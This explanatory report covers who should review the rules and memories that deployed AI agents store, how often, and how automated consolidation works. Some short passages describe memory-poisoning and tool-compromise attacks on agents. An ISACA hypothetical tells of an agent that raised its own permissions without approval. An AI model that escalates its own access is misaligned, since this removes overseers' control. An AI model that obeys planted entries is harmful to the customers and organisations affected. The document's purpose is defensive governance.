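# Human review of the rules and memories that deployed AI agents keep: who should do it and how often

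## What agents keep between sessions, and how a stored line becomes a default

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out tasks by calling tools, such as a search engine, a code editor or a booking system. Many agents keep information between sessions, such as rules their users wrote, preferences and notes on earlier work. Stored state is everything an agent keeps between sessions that can affect what it does later, and an entry is one item of stored state. Reviewing stored state means reading the entries, comparing them with what the people concerned now know and want, and correcting or deleting any that no longer hold.

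*Your AI Is Still Obeying a Rule You Forgot* (2026), by Sam Illingworth, who writes the newsletter *Slow AI*, describes a memory entry that went unreviewed. In 2025 Illingworth told an AI tool that gathers research to bring back only peer-reviewed work. Much of the useful writing on AI and education then began to appear as preprints and as white papers from AI companies, but the entry stayed the same. For months the tool left out work that Illingworth would have wanted to read. It showed no error message because it was following its instructions. "The only symptom of a rule like that is an absence," Illingworth writes. Colleagues kept emailing papers that the tool should have found, and Illingworth took this as a sign of being well connected before thinking to open the memory file.

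This is one person's recollection, published in November 2026, with no count of the missing papers. We can't infer from it how common such rules are, but it illustrates how an instruction given once becomes a default, meaning what the agent does unless someone says otherwise in the current session.

### Where entries live

Illingworth's line stood in a text file that its author could open and read. Other kinds of stored state are harder to inspect.

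An instruction file is a text file of standing rules that an agent reads when it starts. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, write these rules in files named CLAUDE.md, though the program can instead read AGENTS.md, a file that other coding agents use. The file's location determines whether its rules apply to one session, one project, one user or a whole organisation. A file in a user's home folder covers all of that user's projects. A file in a project's repository covers everyone who works on the project, and an administrator can install one that covers every user of a machine. Claude Code combines these files, so a project's rule does not cancel a user's rule, and the model may follow either if they conflict. Anthropic also warns that the model treats the files as context and may not follow them strictly, which makes the effect of any single line harder to trace.

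Automatic memory is the set of entries that the agent or its software writes without anyone asking. Claude Code has it on by default in sessions on a user's own machine. The model saves notes on the user's role and preferences, on corrections, on current work and on where to find outside information. The start of an index file (up to 200 lines or 25 kilobytes) loads with every conversation, and the model opens the detailed notes when it needs them. The notes stay on the user's machine, where the user can read and edit them.

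Memory works differently in OpenAI's coding agent Codex. According to OpenAI's *Memories*, the feature is off until the user enables it, and the software then writes notes in the background, some time after a conversation has gone idle. Users can inspect the files, but OpenAI advises against relying on manual edits. ChatGPT draws on more kinds of material, which can include past chats, files and connected email as well as saved memories, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. OpenAI keeps a saved memory until the user deletes it, but details from past chats can change as the software updates them. All of these products store some entries that the user never asked for.

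With a shared memory store, many sessions read and write the same entries. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* describes a version for developers. The developer attaches the store when a session begins, and the agent sees it as a folder of text files. The agent can write to the store unless the developer chooses read-only access, and what it writes reaches every other session that shares the store. Developers can view and edit the contents through a web console or from their own programs.

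GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, similarly shares facts about a code repository with everyone who uses its memory feature there. Copilot can create a fact only in response to a user with write access to the repository, and the repository's owners can read and delete these facts. Personal preferences stay with the user they came from, although administrators on business plans can also view and delete them. Copilot recalls the relevant facts and preferences when a session starts, according to Microsoft's *Use memory with agents in VS Code*.

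A saved skill holds the instructions for one procedure, such as releasing a new version of a program. Users, project teams and an organisation's administrators can supply skills, and in Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills*, the location of a skill's file again determines where the skill applies. The model reads only the names and descriptions of skills at the start of a session, then loads a skill's full text when a task matches it. Agents also write skills. One command has Claude Code work out how to build and launch a project and save the instructions in the repository for later agents to follow. A skill can also list tools that the agent may use without asking permission, so keeping an old skill may also keep an old permission in place.

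A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. As a session nears that limit, Claude Code replaces the conversation with a summary written by the model, a step Anthropic calls compaction. The summary is used only for the rest of that session, and the user can say beforehand what it should keep. After compaction, Claude Code rereads the project's main CLAUDE.md from disk, but an instruction that the user only typed into the conversation can be lost.

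### From a remark to a booking

*From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) gives a simple example of a user who prefers economy flights and later switches to business class. The software writes the economy preference, stores it, and retrieves it, and the agent then acts on it.

Cloudflare's *How Agent Memory works*, the documentation of a memory service for developers, describes the first two steps in detail. A model picks out items worth keeping from the conversation. It classes each one as a fact, an event, an instruction or a task, and gives it a topic key, a short label such as "editor preference". The software then compares the new item with older ones. If a new fact or instruction has the same topic key as an earlier one, it replaces the earlier one in searches, though the old version stays in the history. If the model files a preference for business class and a preference for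 economy under different keys, both stay current.

Retrieval comes weeks or months later, for example when the user asks for a flight to Oslo. Cloudflare's service searches by keyword, by topic key and by similarity of meaning, ranks what it finds, and composes an answer from the top entries. An instruction file loads at the start without any such search, so all of its lines reach the model whether or not they are relevant to the task.

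When the booking tool needs a cabin class and the user has not mentioned one, the agent fills in "economy" from a stored preference. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on agents with persistent state, highlights that a stored preference can silently fix the details of a tool call in this way. The user who receives the ticket may never see the entry behind it.

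### Where a person could check, and why a stale entry stays quiet

The earliest chance to review an entry is write approval, when a person consents to the entry before the software saves it. In May 2026, GitHub (2026) changed Copilot's permission prompt to show whether the new entry will be private or visible to everyone who contributes to the repository. Claude Code notifies the user with a message such as "Saved 2 memories" instead of requesting approval. Codex writes later, when the user may have left. A check at this step can catch a mistake or an overly broad scope, but not an entry that will go out of date, because the entry is still correct when it is written.

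A person can open the list of stored entries and read them, but how much they learn depends on what the software saved alongside the text. Provenance is the record of who or what wrote an entry, when, and from which source; the rationale is the recorded reason for adding it. A sample entry that GitHub (2026) published includes both a source and a reason. It states that a version number must match in three files, cites a line in each, and explains that a mismatch can break the connection between them. Many entries include less. Claude Code records when it wrote each automatic note, but it deletes old session transcripts after a set period and keeps the notes, so a note can outlast the conversation that would explain it. For instruction files, Anthropic suggests comments that the program removes before the model reads the file, and people can use these to record a rationale.

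Anthropic's shared stores keep a version for every change, including deletions, though the company may discard older versions after 30 days. These versions provide part of an audit log, which records every creation, change, deletion and use of an entry and is kept apart from the entries themselves.

A command in Claude Code lists the instruction files that loaded, and ChatGPT may show sources beneath a reply. OpenAI cautions that these sources may not include every factor that shaped the reply, and that the summary of what ChatGPT remembers may omit details. Asking the agent to state its rules also has limits, and Illingworth writes that doing so would not have found the forgotten line.

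The person can then only compare the agent's action with what they wanted. A traveller may well notice that the agent has booked an economy ticket, but mistakes in filtering papers are harder to notice because the reader never sees the papers that were wrongly removed.

A stale entry, one that was right when written but no longer is, can pass through all of these steps unnoticed. The text is well formed, the software loads it correctly and the agent follows it. Ding and colleagues note that stale memory can override fresh observation because nothing marks it as expired. Some entries are checked before use. For example, Copilot compares a repository fact's citations with the current code and uses the fact only if the code still supports it. This works because the software can look up what the fact describes. GitHub has no equivalent check for personal preferences, and Copilot relies on its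 own judgment of whether a preference still applies. Illingworth's rule became outdated because of a change in academic publishing, which nothing in the memory file would have registered.

### Four faults

A reviewer looks for four faults in the store, not just stale entries, and an entry's wording rarely reveals any of them.

An entry can be wrong from the start. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* how this happens when software draws lessons from an agent's past runs. The record shows whether a task succeeded but not which of the many actions made the difference, so the software has to guess. An agent can also simply write down a fact incorrectly. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) is about consolidation, which the company calls dreaming, where software rereads, corrects, merges and deletes entries between sessions. In one of its examples,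 from the video game Pokémon Red, Claude noted the wrong location for a Pokémon Center and got lost as a result (retold in Chinese by the news site IT之家 in *Anthropic 研究称 Claude AI 智能体可以靠“做梦”变得更聪明*). To find an error like this, the reviewer has to go back to the original record.

Checking a stale entry against the original record doesn't help, because the two agree. *Governance-State Corruption in Long-Term Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) writes a stored item as m = (x, g), where x is the content and g is the status, such as current, superseded or deleted. An item's content can be accurate even when its status makes it invalid to use. For example, it remains true that the user once asked for economy flights, but the switch to business class superseded that request. Entries can also go stale when agents share memory. In an example from *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026),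 one agent updates a customer's shipping address while another keeps retrieving the old one. To catch a stale entry, a reviewer needs to know the current facts, and a recorded reason helps. If Illingworth's line had included a reason, a later reader could have asked whether it still held.

The third fault is a sound entry applied outside its scope. *MemSecBench* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on agent memory, describes rules that lose a condition attached to them, such as an exception or the task they were meant for. If a programmer saves one team's indentation rule in the file for all projects, the agent also applies it to the code of teams that never adopted it. Private material can reach the wrong agent in the same way. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* describes a customer-support agent that retrieves billing notes intended only for finance agents. To catch this fault,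 the reviewer has to check where an entry loads and for whom.

An agent can also store an entry that nobody authorised. *MemSecBench* defines this fault as treating material from an untrusted or lower-ranking source as if it had authority, whether or not the material is accurate. The source may be an attacker's web page, but it need not be hostile. Copilot, for example, can pick up facts from proposed code changes that a team closed without accepting, although its check against the current code should keep those facts from having any effect. Codex has a setting that keeps conversations out of memory if they involve web searches or other outside material. Unless an entry's source is recorded, a reviewer has little chance of telling whether it was unauthorised or a colleague wrote it on purpose.

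### Who should look, and how often

Anthropic advises users to check their instruction files "periodically" for outdated or conflicting rules, but doesn't say how often. OpenAI recommends keeping required team guidance in AGENTS.md or in documentation stored with the code, and Microsoft recommends using files that go through the team's normal review. But that review only covers a rule when somebody proposes to add or change it, so rules that nobody edits don't get checked again.

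Old entries need review even when nobody has proposed to change them. The reviewer could be the user, an owner (a named person answerable for a set of entries), or software that passes only doubtful cases to a person. A periodic review checks entries on fixed dates, while expiry removes an entry after a set time unless someone renews it. A change in the work itself can also prompt a review. Who should review and how often depend on each other. Software can reread a whole store every night, but it may have no way to detect that its user has changed their mind. The user knows that but has less time to read, especially as instruction files grow.

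## The view that every agent needs a named human reviewer

On this view, someone must be accountable for an agent's stored entries, and the organisation should know who approved each change, because those entries determine much of what the agent does next. GitLab, which runs a software development platform, warns reviewers of its own instruction files that "there is no gradual rollout and no feature flag". A bad line affects every contributor's agent as soon as a new session loads it. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) points out that an error saved in automatic memory can also keep shaping an agent's behaviour after the original conversation has left the model's context.

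People also know things about an entry that its text doesn't contain. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) examined 2,870 pull requests (proposed changes that others can comment on before a maintainer accepts them) that changed instruction files in 2,246 public repositories. Faulty code may fail a test, but no test shows whether a rule is necessary or still wanted. On one project, a reviewer asked whether the maintainers wanted agents to use a certain construct at all. On another, a reviewer pointed out that a problem described in the file should no longer occur because the project had since adopted a Ruby version manager.

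AI reviewers rarely raised such points. Whether a rule should exist came up in 3.9% of human comments and 0.2% of AI comments, while formatting and structure accounted for 2.8% of human comments and 19.0% of AI comments. The AI reviewers may not have been asked to look deeper, so Yang and colleagues also ran a direct test. They gave three coding agents the full repositories and counted how many of 1,912 verified human concerns each one found. The best agent found 3.9%, the worst found 1.3%, and all three together found 6.9%.

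These figures probably understate what software can do now. Each agent ran only once, used models that newer ones have since surpassed, and got no credit for valid points that the human reviewers had missed. But even a better model can't read a decision that nobody wrote down. In *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, Zarzycki (2026) checked 22,854 popular repositories and found instruction files in 26.3% of them. Zarzycki estimated, with the help of language models, that 74.0% of the directives in those files give no reason. To learn whether such a rule still matters, a reviewer often has to ask someone who was there when it was written.

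The remaining argument is that nobody checks a store that has no owner. In about 72% of the pull requests that Yang and colleagues studied, no reviewer made a substantive comment on the instruction file. In a third of all the pull requests, reviewers commented only on other parts of the change. In another quarter, no human or AI reviewer commented on any part of it, not counting messages from bots that had skipped the review or failed to complete it. The study doesn't compare projects that name an owner with projects that don't, so it doesn't show that naming one would fix this neglect.

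### Five candidates for the job

The user is the obvious person to review entries about personal preferences. Only Illingworth could know that preprints had become worth reading, or easily change the line. But users forget what they have stored and may not reread it. In *MemoSync*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 developers who regularly use coding agents and found that they rarely read their instruction files in full as the files grew. Users also want convenience. An entry that lets the agent skip a confirmation saves the user time, but a resulting mistake may harm a customer or colleague instead.

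The maintainers of a code repository know its commands, its conventions and the history behind its odd rules. They can delete a rule and often remove the need for it. UT Austin's *Repository memory*, a set of teaching slides, gives the example of a written warning against editing a generated web page by hand. A test that fails when the page is out of date can replace the warning, and no agent has to read it. But maintainers can't see the automatic memory on each contributor's laptop, which may contain a project rule that nobody else's agent has. They also tend to have written the repository's rules themselves, which makes it harder for them to notice when a rule is unclear or unnecessary.

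A business owner, the manager responsible for a process such as refunds or purchasing, knows what the agent is for and when policy has changed. Microsoft's identity system for agents, Entra Agent ID, calls this person the "sponsor". According to Microsoft, the sponsor is accountable for the agent's purpose and takes part in access reviews, but has no technical administrative access. A separate technical administrator, whom Microsoft calls the "owner", manages configuration and credentials. The sponsor may therefore know that an entry is wrong but need someone else to remove it.

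Business owners also benefit when the agent works quickly and with few interruptions. Six cyber-security agencies from five countries illustrate the risk in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). In their scenario, an organisation gives a purchasing agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts "to reduce friction", and evaluates its permissions only at first deployment. An attacker later compromises a minor tool the agent uses, and can then alter contracts and approve payments.

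A security or privacy team knows how an attacker might plant an entry and which data an agent should not hold. It can cut off a tool or block a whole store, but it can't tell whether the returns policy in an entry is still correct. It also has a reason to remove too much, because people blame it for leaks more often than for slow service. Still, its knowledge is hard to replace. One reviewer in the pull-request study noticed that permission to run any file-printing command might let an agent read a file of passwords and send it to the model. Only 1.6% of human comments were about security, either because such problems are uncommon or because ordinary reviewers seldom look for them.

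An independent auditor has no stake in any particular entry and can check whether the other reviewers did their work. ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, published a hypothetical case in which an auditor asks why an account had extra privileges for 30 minutes. The auditor finds a log entry but no request or human approval, because the agent had raised its own permissions. Auditors can report such a gap, but if they edited entries they would be auditing their own work. They also review decisions after the fact and depend on records, so they may miss a bad decision that was well documented.

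No user, maintainer, manager or member of the security staff can judge an agent's whole store of rules and memories alone. Dividing ownership by scope works better. Users own the entries that affect only them, maintainers or managers own those a group shares, and security staff have a veto over entries that involve data and permissions.

### Before an entry is saved, and afterwards

A person who approves an entry before the agent saves it can still see the conversation behind it. *Memory Is a Derivation* proposes a standard for these entries, that the history available at the time of writing should support them. The paper also tests whether language models can apply that standard to 391 labelled entries from two memory-writing systems. When given more of the history, some models wrongly rejected fewer valid entries, but they were inconsistent at rejecting unsupported ones. A person who knows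 what was meant can often tell quickly whether an entry is supported.

The approver can also reject an entry that is true but useless. *AGENTS.md* in systemd, software that starts and manages services on many Linux computers, asks contributors to add an instruction only after seeing an agent get that point wrong. Approval is also the best time to ask for the reason behind a rule, while the person who wants it still remembers.

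Other faults appear only later. A later reviewer can check whether an entry still matches the facts, how the agent has used it, and whether it conflicts with another entry, even if both looked sensible when they were approved. Permissions need this later review as much as text does. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that if a system checks entitlements only at start-up, an attacker can exploit a stale "allow" decision.

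Later review also has a weakness, because the original conversation may no longer be available. A reviewer who finds "always refund late parcels" with no source recorded can't tell whether the agent dropped a condition. Write approval and later review therefore depend on each other. The approver records the source and the reason, and the later reviewer uses them to decide whether the entry still holds.

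The agent can take on part of this work. UT Austin makes the person responsible for choosing what deserves lasting attention, reviewing instructions that affect future work, and resolving conflicts between policy, evidence and intent. The agent proposes the narrowest place to store a fact, verifies the files, commands and assumptions that an entry mentions, and updates or removes guidance when a code change makes it invalid. In the system that Zhang and colleagues built, the agent similarly proposes entries and the developer reviews, edits and scopes them.

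This division suits facts the agent can look up. If a developer fixes the bug behind a workaround, the agent can see the fix and delete the note in the same change, but it can't see that a manager has changed their mind about discounts. Deleting a preference or a policy should therefore require a person's consent. An agent is also a poor judge of its own instructions. Yang and colleagues found that the reviewing agents loaded the instruction file into their own context and in several cases obeyed the rules they were supposed to assess.

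### What projects and official bodies already ask for

Zarzycki estimates that 44.3% of repositories with instruction files already have at least one rule about the files themselves. Agents also help edit these files. AI tools left a marker on 24.5% of the commits (saved changes) that touched them, and the share made with AI help is probably higher because many tools leave no marker.

GitLab has one of the most detailed procedures. Every change to its folder of agent instructions needs a dedicated review and approval from a named person, called a "directly responsible individual". A file called CODEOWNERS lists who must approve changes to which files. GitLab uses it to send each generated rule to the team that owns the documentation behind that rule.

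Software produces most of these rules once a week by condensing GitLab's ordinary documentation. It opens a proposed change for each team, and GitLab's AI assistant reviews the draft first. A person then checks the draft against the exact version of the documentation the software used, looking for dropped rules, lost exceptions and unsupported statements. The reviewer has to cite the relevant passage for each piece of lost content. The software never merges a change by itself. Anyone who wants a rule with no basis in the documentation has to justify it, and GitLab treats the rule as temporary. Anyone who wants to change the writing standards that agents follow edits the style guide that people also use, according to GitLab's *AI agent instruction files for documentation*.

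In OpenStack's *Agentic Coding*, the developers of Nova, part of the OpenStack cloud software, discourage project rules that only agents would see. They want people to prune AGENTS.md as it approaches 100 lines, before adding more. Personal preferences go into local files that the project doesn't review, which keeps the shared file short but means no second person reads those preferences.

verl-omni's *Editing Agent Instructions*, from an open-source machine-learning project, contains a checklist for anyone who changes these files. Would an agent do the wrong thing without the rule? Does it contradict another guide? Has the author removed something to make room for it, and tested that an agent follows it? The project adapted the list from its sister project verl, which had adapted it from vLLM, so maintainers are evidently copying review practice from one another.

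A dedicated review like GitLab's addresses the risk that reviewers will focus on the code instead of the instruction file. In 69% of the cases in Yang and colleagues' pull-request data, that file arrived with other changed files, typically four. Two-thirds of the pull requests only added instructions, so reviewers had no earlier wording to compare. The projects' documents show what maintainers ask for but not how often people comply.

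Governments ask for named responsibility in more general terms. Singapore's digital technology regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), recommends in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) that organisations define who is responsible for what and require human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency addresses stored state more directly. It wants government agencies to clarify who may decide what, and to define the scope, retention, provenance and deletion of an agent's memory.

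Microsoft requires a human sponsor when someone creates an agent identity, according to its *Assign Sponsors and Owners to Agent Identities*. But a sponsor could review an agent's access faithfully without ever checking its memory. Deloitte, a consultancy, recommends a named owner for the memory itself, along with expiry dates and scheduled checks, in *Deploying AI Agents You Can Trust*, but gives no results from organisations that have tried this.

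### A customer-service agent with 30 staff

Suppose a retailer has 30 customer-service staff in three teams: deliveries, returns and billing. They all use one agent, which looks up orders, drafts replies and issues small refunds. Company rules cover matters such as refund limits and identity checks. Team rules cover how each team handles its own cases. Personal memories hold each employee's working preferences, such as short drafts or a certain greeting. The retailer could divide the work like this:

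| Layer | Who proposes | Who approves | Who reviews later | Who can delete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company rules | Any employee, or the agent | The head of customer service, plus the privacy and security lead if the rule touches data or permissions | The same people | The head of customer service; the privacy and security lead can suspend a rule at once |
| Team rules | Any team member, or the agent | The team leader | The team leader | The team leader or the head of customer service |
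| Personal memories | The employee, or the agent | The employee | The employee | The employee; the privacy and security lead can remove customers' data |

Team leaders don't routinely read personal memories in this arrangement. Notes on how 30 people work could easily become a way of monitoring them, and employees know better than a manager whether they still prefer short drafts. If each employee has 20 personal entries and each entry takes a minute to check, a central reviewer would need ten hours, while each employee could check their own in 20 minutes.

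Now suppose a courier strike begins. An employee on the deliveries team tells the agent to refund missing parcels without the usual waiting period while the strike lasts. The agent proposes a rule for the deliveries team, the narrowest scope that covers the cases, and attaches the conversation. The team leader notices that the proposed text omits the words "while the strike lasts", restores them and approves the rule. When the strike ends, the rule still matches the conversation, but the team leader knows the strike is over and deletes the rule.

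If layers conflict, a company rule overrides a team rule, which overrides a personal preference. Team leaders settle disputes within their teams. If billing has a rule that every refund must wait ten days, the head of customer service decides which rule applies to the missing parcels. If the privacy and security lead has suspended a rule, it stays suspended until the lead and the head of customer service agree or a director named in advance decides.

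The software won't necessarily apply that order. ROOST, an open-source project for online safety tools, has written practices for its own repositories that give precedence to the AGENTS.md file closest to the work, so a team's file could override the company's. With Claude Code, the model may follow either file. The retailer should therefore set its refund limit in the payment system, where no stored instruction can raise it. OpenStack similarly prefers automatic checks to written instructions wherever a check can enforce the rule.

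Some entries look personal but affect other people, so ownership has to depend on an entry's effects, whoever typed it. For example, an employee might ask the agent to remember to skip identity questions for regular callers. That would weaken a protection for customers, so the entry belongs with the company rules, and the head of customer service and the privacy and security lead should refuse it.

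Reading the entries won't reveal every problem. The cyber-security agencies describe a customer-support agent whose organisation adds a third-party scheduling component without properly reviewing its privileges. An attacker takes over the component, uses old authorisations that the agent still relies on, and reaches the agents that handle billing and refunds. At the retailer, the privacy and security lead should therefore check permissions whenever someone connects a new tool, even if no written rule has changed. An auditor from outside customer service could sample entries from the company and team layers and ask each entry's owner who approved it and what the owner last checked.

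### When the owner is only a name

A retailer could fill in that table and still have nobody reading the entries. *AI Agents and AGENTS.md Files (Draft)*, from the Apache Software Foundation, which supports many open-source projects, warns that rules requiring a named person's approval "cannot make that approval considered". The draft, which is not yet official guidance, mainly covers text that agents publish, but the same applies to what they store. In the pull-request study, 18.9% of the human comments on instruction files were bare approvals such as "LGTM" ("looks good to me").

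Staff turnover can also leave an agent with a named reviewer who lacks the knowledge to review it. Microsoft's *Design Identity Governance Access Controls for Agents* warns that sponsors may leave without handing over their responsibility. By default, Microsoft's system then passes the role to the sponsor's manager, according to judeper's *Control 2.26*, an independent guide to the product. That manager may have no idea why an entry exists.

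A named owner can review an agent's store properly when they have working time set aside for it and the store is small enough to read in that time. Line limits help keep the store small, but verl-omni limits its main file to 200 lines and each linked guide to 300, so the total can still grow as guides are added.

The owner also needs the authority to delete entries. Someone who has to win an argument before removing a line will usually leave it in. A sponsor without technical access needs an administrator who must act on their decisions. A version history makes deletion less risky because the owner can restore an entry. In GitHub's *Your contributors are AI-first now. Is your project?*, Nicholas Tindle, an engineer at the open-source agent project AutoGPT, describes how the team put AGENTS.md files everywhere and ended up distracting its agents. He advises rereading the files if behaviour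 gets worse. The Apache Software Foundation tells projects to delete any rule they won't enforce and to reread the file whenever they change their automation.

Finally, the owner should record which entry they checked, the date, the source they compared it with and their decision. Citing the relevant passage, as GitLab requires, is better evidence of a review than ticking a box, because it is hard to do without opening the document. IMDA recommends regular audits of human oversight, including how often people override an agent and how quickly they respond. These audits are meant to catch automation bias, the tendency to accept whatever a machine proposes. If an owner approves everything within seconds, the proposals may simply have been good, so an auditor should recheck some of the approved entries and count the faults the owner missed.

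The objection is harder to answer for organisations with many agents. When Microsoft announced its identity system, it told customers to expect thousands or even millions of agents and wrote that "manual oversight isn't possible", but it still required a human sponsor for each one. IMDA also accepts that people can't continuously oversee every agent's work at scale. If one person sponsors 500 agents with 20 entries each, spending a minute on each entry would take about 167 hours, or roughly four working weeks. That sponsor can decide what to do about the entries that need a decision, but something else has to read most of them.

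## The view that software should do the upkeep and people the exceptions

A sponsor who can't read 10,000 entries may still have time for the few that look doubtful. Supporters of automated upkeep want software to read every entry, correct or retire the ones that the evidence contradicts, and refer only the cases it can't settle to a person. If, for illustration, the software referred 2% of the entries, the sponsor would have 200 to judge, which would take a little over three hours instead of 167. The saving is worthwhile only if the software can identify the entries that need a person's judgment.

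Agents write notes much faster than people can read them. In Anthropic's memory study of 6 November 2026, an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, played Pokémon Red for about 10,000 steps. It filled 413 files with roughly 978,000 characters, according to РБК-Україна's *Claude навчився "спати", як людина*. A person would need about eleven hours to read those notes once, and many were soon out of date because the game state kept changing.

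Software can also look up where an entry came from. A person who finds "always refund late parcels" has to remember the conversation it came from or go looking for it, whereas a program can search a hundred transcripts for the passage. It can also find patterns across sessions that someone reading one session at a time would miss. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) gives the examples of recurring mistakes, working methods that several agents settle on, and preferences a team shares.

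An agent also has to decide what is worth remembering before it knows what comes next, as Anthropic explains of Claude. Software that rereads the session later has hindsight. 机器之心's *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好* (2026), a Chinese account of the study, traces the idea to "sleep-time compute", a proposal by researchers at the company Letta and at UC Berkeley that a model should use the idle time between interactions to reorganise material it already has.

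Anthropic has been moving in this direction for some time. In *memory and dreaming for self learning agents*, the transcript of a talk on the company's memory features, the speaker describes leaving more decisions to the model as agents improved. Claude now manages its memory as ordinary files.

### What a consolidation run does

Anthropic announced dreaming, its version of consolidation, at a developer conference on 6 May 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic is letting Claude agents ‘dream’* (2026). The feature is part of Managed Agents, the company's hosted service for running agents, and is still a research preview.

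Anthropic's developer documentation, *Dreams*, describes how a Claude model can update an agent's memory store. The developer selects one existing store, 1 to 100 past sessions and a Claude model. They can also add instructions, such as to concentrate on coding preferences and ignore one-off debugging notes. The software copies the store. The model then reads the entries alongside the session transcripts, merges duplicates, replaces stale or contradicted entries with the latest value, and adds patterns it has found across the sessions. A run usually takes a few minutes to a few hours.

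The result is a second store, and the original stays unchanged. The developer can read the new store in a web console, then attach it to future sessions or delete it. If the run fails or someone cancels it, the partial result remains for inspection. The developer can also watch what the model reads and writes during the run, and can read the transcript afterwards.

Anthropic lets developers choose whether dreaming updates memory automatically or a person reviews the changes first. Automatic updates save the most time, but an error can reach every agent that uses the store before anyone sees it. Reviewing the changes first catches some of those errors but brings back some of the reading that the software was supposed to save. The new store may group and word its entries differently, so a reviewer can't just compare the two versions line by line. A list of the entries that the model deleted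 or changed in meaning, each with the passage that justified the change, would be much quicker to check.

A reviewer who disagrees with one line has to edit it in the new store. Anthropic warns that instructions to change a particular sentence generally have no effect, because instructions steer the whole run. The documentation also allows a developer to attach the new store alongside the old one, which would give the agent access to the stale entries again.

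Even software can't reread everything constantly. Anthropic charges for the text the model processes, so the cost rises roughly in line with the number and length of the sessions. At the retailer with 30 customer-service staff, if each person had four sessions a day, there would be 120 a day, which is more than a single run accepts.

It is also hard to tell whether a run has improved the store. Anthropic reports that the legal AI company Harvey found its agents' completion rates rose about sixfold with dreaming in its own tests, but the announcement omits the starting rate and the number of tasks. Arize, which sells tools for monitoring AI systems, considers Anthropic's design the more cautious of the two it compared, but still advises teams to check whether their own version helps the agent or gradually makes it worse.

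### A false note in Pokémon Red

Anthropic's study includes a case in which consolidation changed what an agent did next. Qubit's *Az Anthropic álmodni tanítja az AI-modelljeit, hogy kijavítsák a saját emlékeiket*, a Hungarian report on the study, gives the fullest account. In the game, the player must cross Mt. Moon, a cave system with its entrance in the west and its exit in the east. A Pokémon Center, where the player's creatures recover, is near the entrance. Claude used the building as a landmark but wrongly recorded it as being on the eastern side, so whenever Claude left the building, it acted as though it had already crossed the mountain.

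The cave also has a one-way ledge near its entrance that drops the player back onto the road they came from. With the false note in its memory, Claude fell from that ledge three times, walked back to the previous town and never reached Cerulean City, on the far side of the cave. The researchers then ran dreaming on the same folder. The model compared the notes with the word-for-word log of the session, found the error and corrected it. With the corrected note, Claude went straight back into the cave and reached Cerulean City in slightly under 2,000 steps.

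Both attempts started from the same notes, so the correction is a plausible reason for the different outcome. But this is one example, and Claude might have taken a different route on another attempt even without the correction. The error was also easy to settle, because the log contained the right answer and building locations in Pokémon Red are fixed.

The same study compared Sonnet 3.7 with a much newer model, Claude Fable 5. After about 10,000 steps, Sonnet 3.7 had its 413 files and one gym badge, the game's measure of progress. Fable 5 had four badges and ten files with about 43,400 characters. At one point Sonnet 3.7 spent 17 steps creating and deleting files without making a move in the game. Fable 5 wrote down strategies and rules it had worked out, which it would otherwise have lost, and left out things it could read from the screen, such as its money or its position on the map.

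This comparison can't show that keeping fewer notes makes an agent play better. Thomas points out in *Claude tournait en rond dans Pokémon* that it covers one game per model and isn't a statistical comparison. The models also differ in much more than note-taking. Fable 5 came out more than a year later and may simply be better at the game. Better play could even explain the shorter notes, since a player who understands the game knows what is worth writing down. To separate these effects, the researchers would have to run one model many times with each style of note-taking.

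Another Anthropic experiment comes closer to this because it varied the instructions given to models. Qubit reports that the more capable Claude models did better when the researchers told them only that they could take notes for later tasks and let them decide what to write. *Anthropic 揭秘 Claude 智能体记忆架构* (杨, 2026) reports that a fixed rule to record only failures reduced the benefit of memory. It also describes a test with questions about a database, in which models could learn from their wrong answers. Sonnet 4.6 saved unchecked guesses, while the newer Opus 5 saved rules it had verified. This supports the view that as models improve, people should leave more of the upkeep to them, at least where a game or a test provides a score.

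Anthropic also tried consolidation on about 350,000 internal documents from Stainless, a software company it bought in May 2026. Reading them at one minute each would take one person nearly three years of full-time work. Over 128 successive sessions, agents running on Claude Opus 5 wrote and corrected a wiki. The researchers used 25 test questions to measure how well the wiki worked as the only source for answers. As it grew, the share of marking criteria that the answers met rose from 13% to 48%.

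Searching the original documents without the wiki scored 53%, so the finished wiki on its own did slightly worse than ordinary search. Using both scored 61% and used about 20,000 fewer tokens (the small units of text that models process) per question. In a separate test on documents about company mergers, Claude correctly answered 87% of questions that required several sources when it used its wiki, compared with 73% when it searched the documents directly, according to the Hungarian business site Portfolio. A condensed store therefore seems to work best when the agent can still consult the originals. The documents contained the answers to all these questions, but a traveller's change of mind about cabin class may not be written down anywhere.

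### Retiring entries after the facts change

*TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when old entries stay available after the facts have changed. Its system gives each entry a key, such as "cabin class", and a value, such as "economy". The keys are much like Cloudflare's topic keys. Two entries conflict if they have the same key and incompatible values. The system retrieves only active entries, and it archives an entry when new evidence contradicts it often enough. People can still inspect archived entries, and an entry can become active again if the evidence changes back.

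In the main simulation, the agent had to choose the right tool for each of 160 tasks, split into four phases of 40. The researchers repeated it with 50 random variations. At first the agent's experience was a good guide. In the third phase, the reversal, a different tool became the right one, and the agent could learn this only from the results of its choices. A second version used real data files and software libraries. A third used preferences, with an old user profile and newer feedback that contradicted it.

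The table gives the share of tasks that each approach got right during the reversal.

| Test | Keep every entry active | No memory | Retire contradicted entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated tool choice | 21.0% | 30.9% | 95.0% |
| Tool choice with real files | 20.3% | 29.8% | 95.0% |
| Changed preferences | 13.8% | 83.7% | 87.2% |

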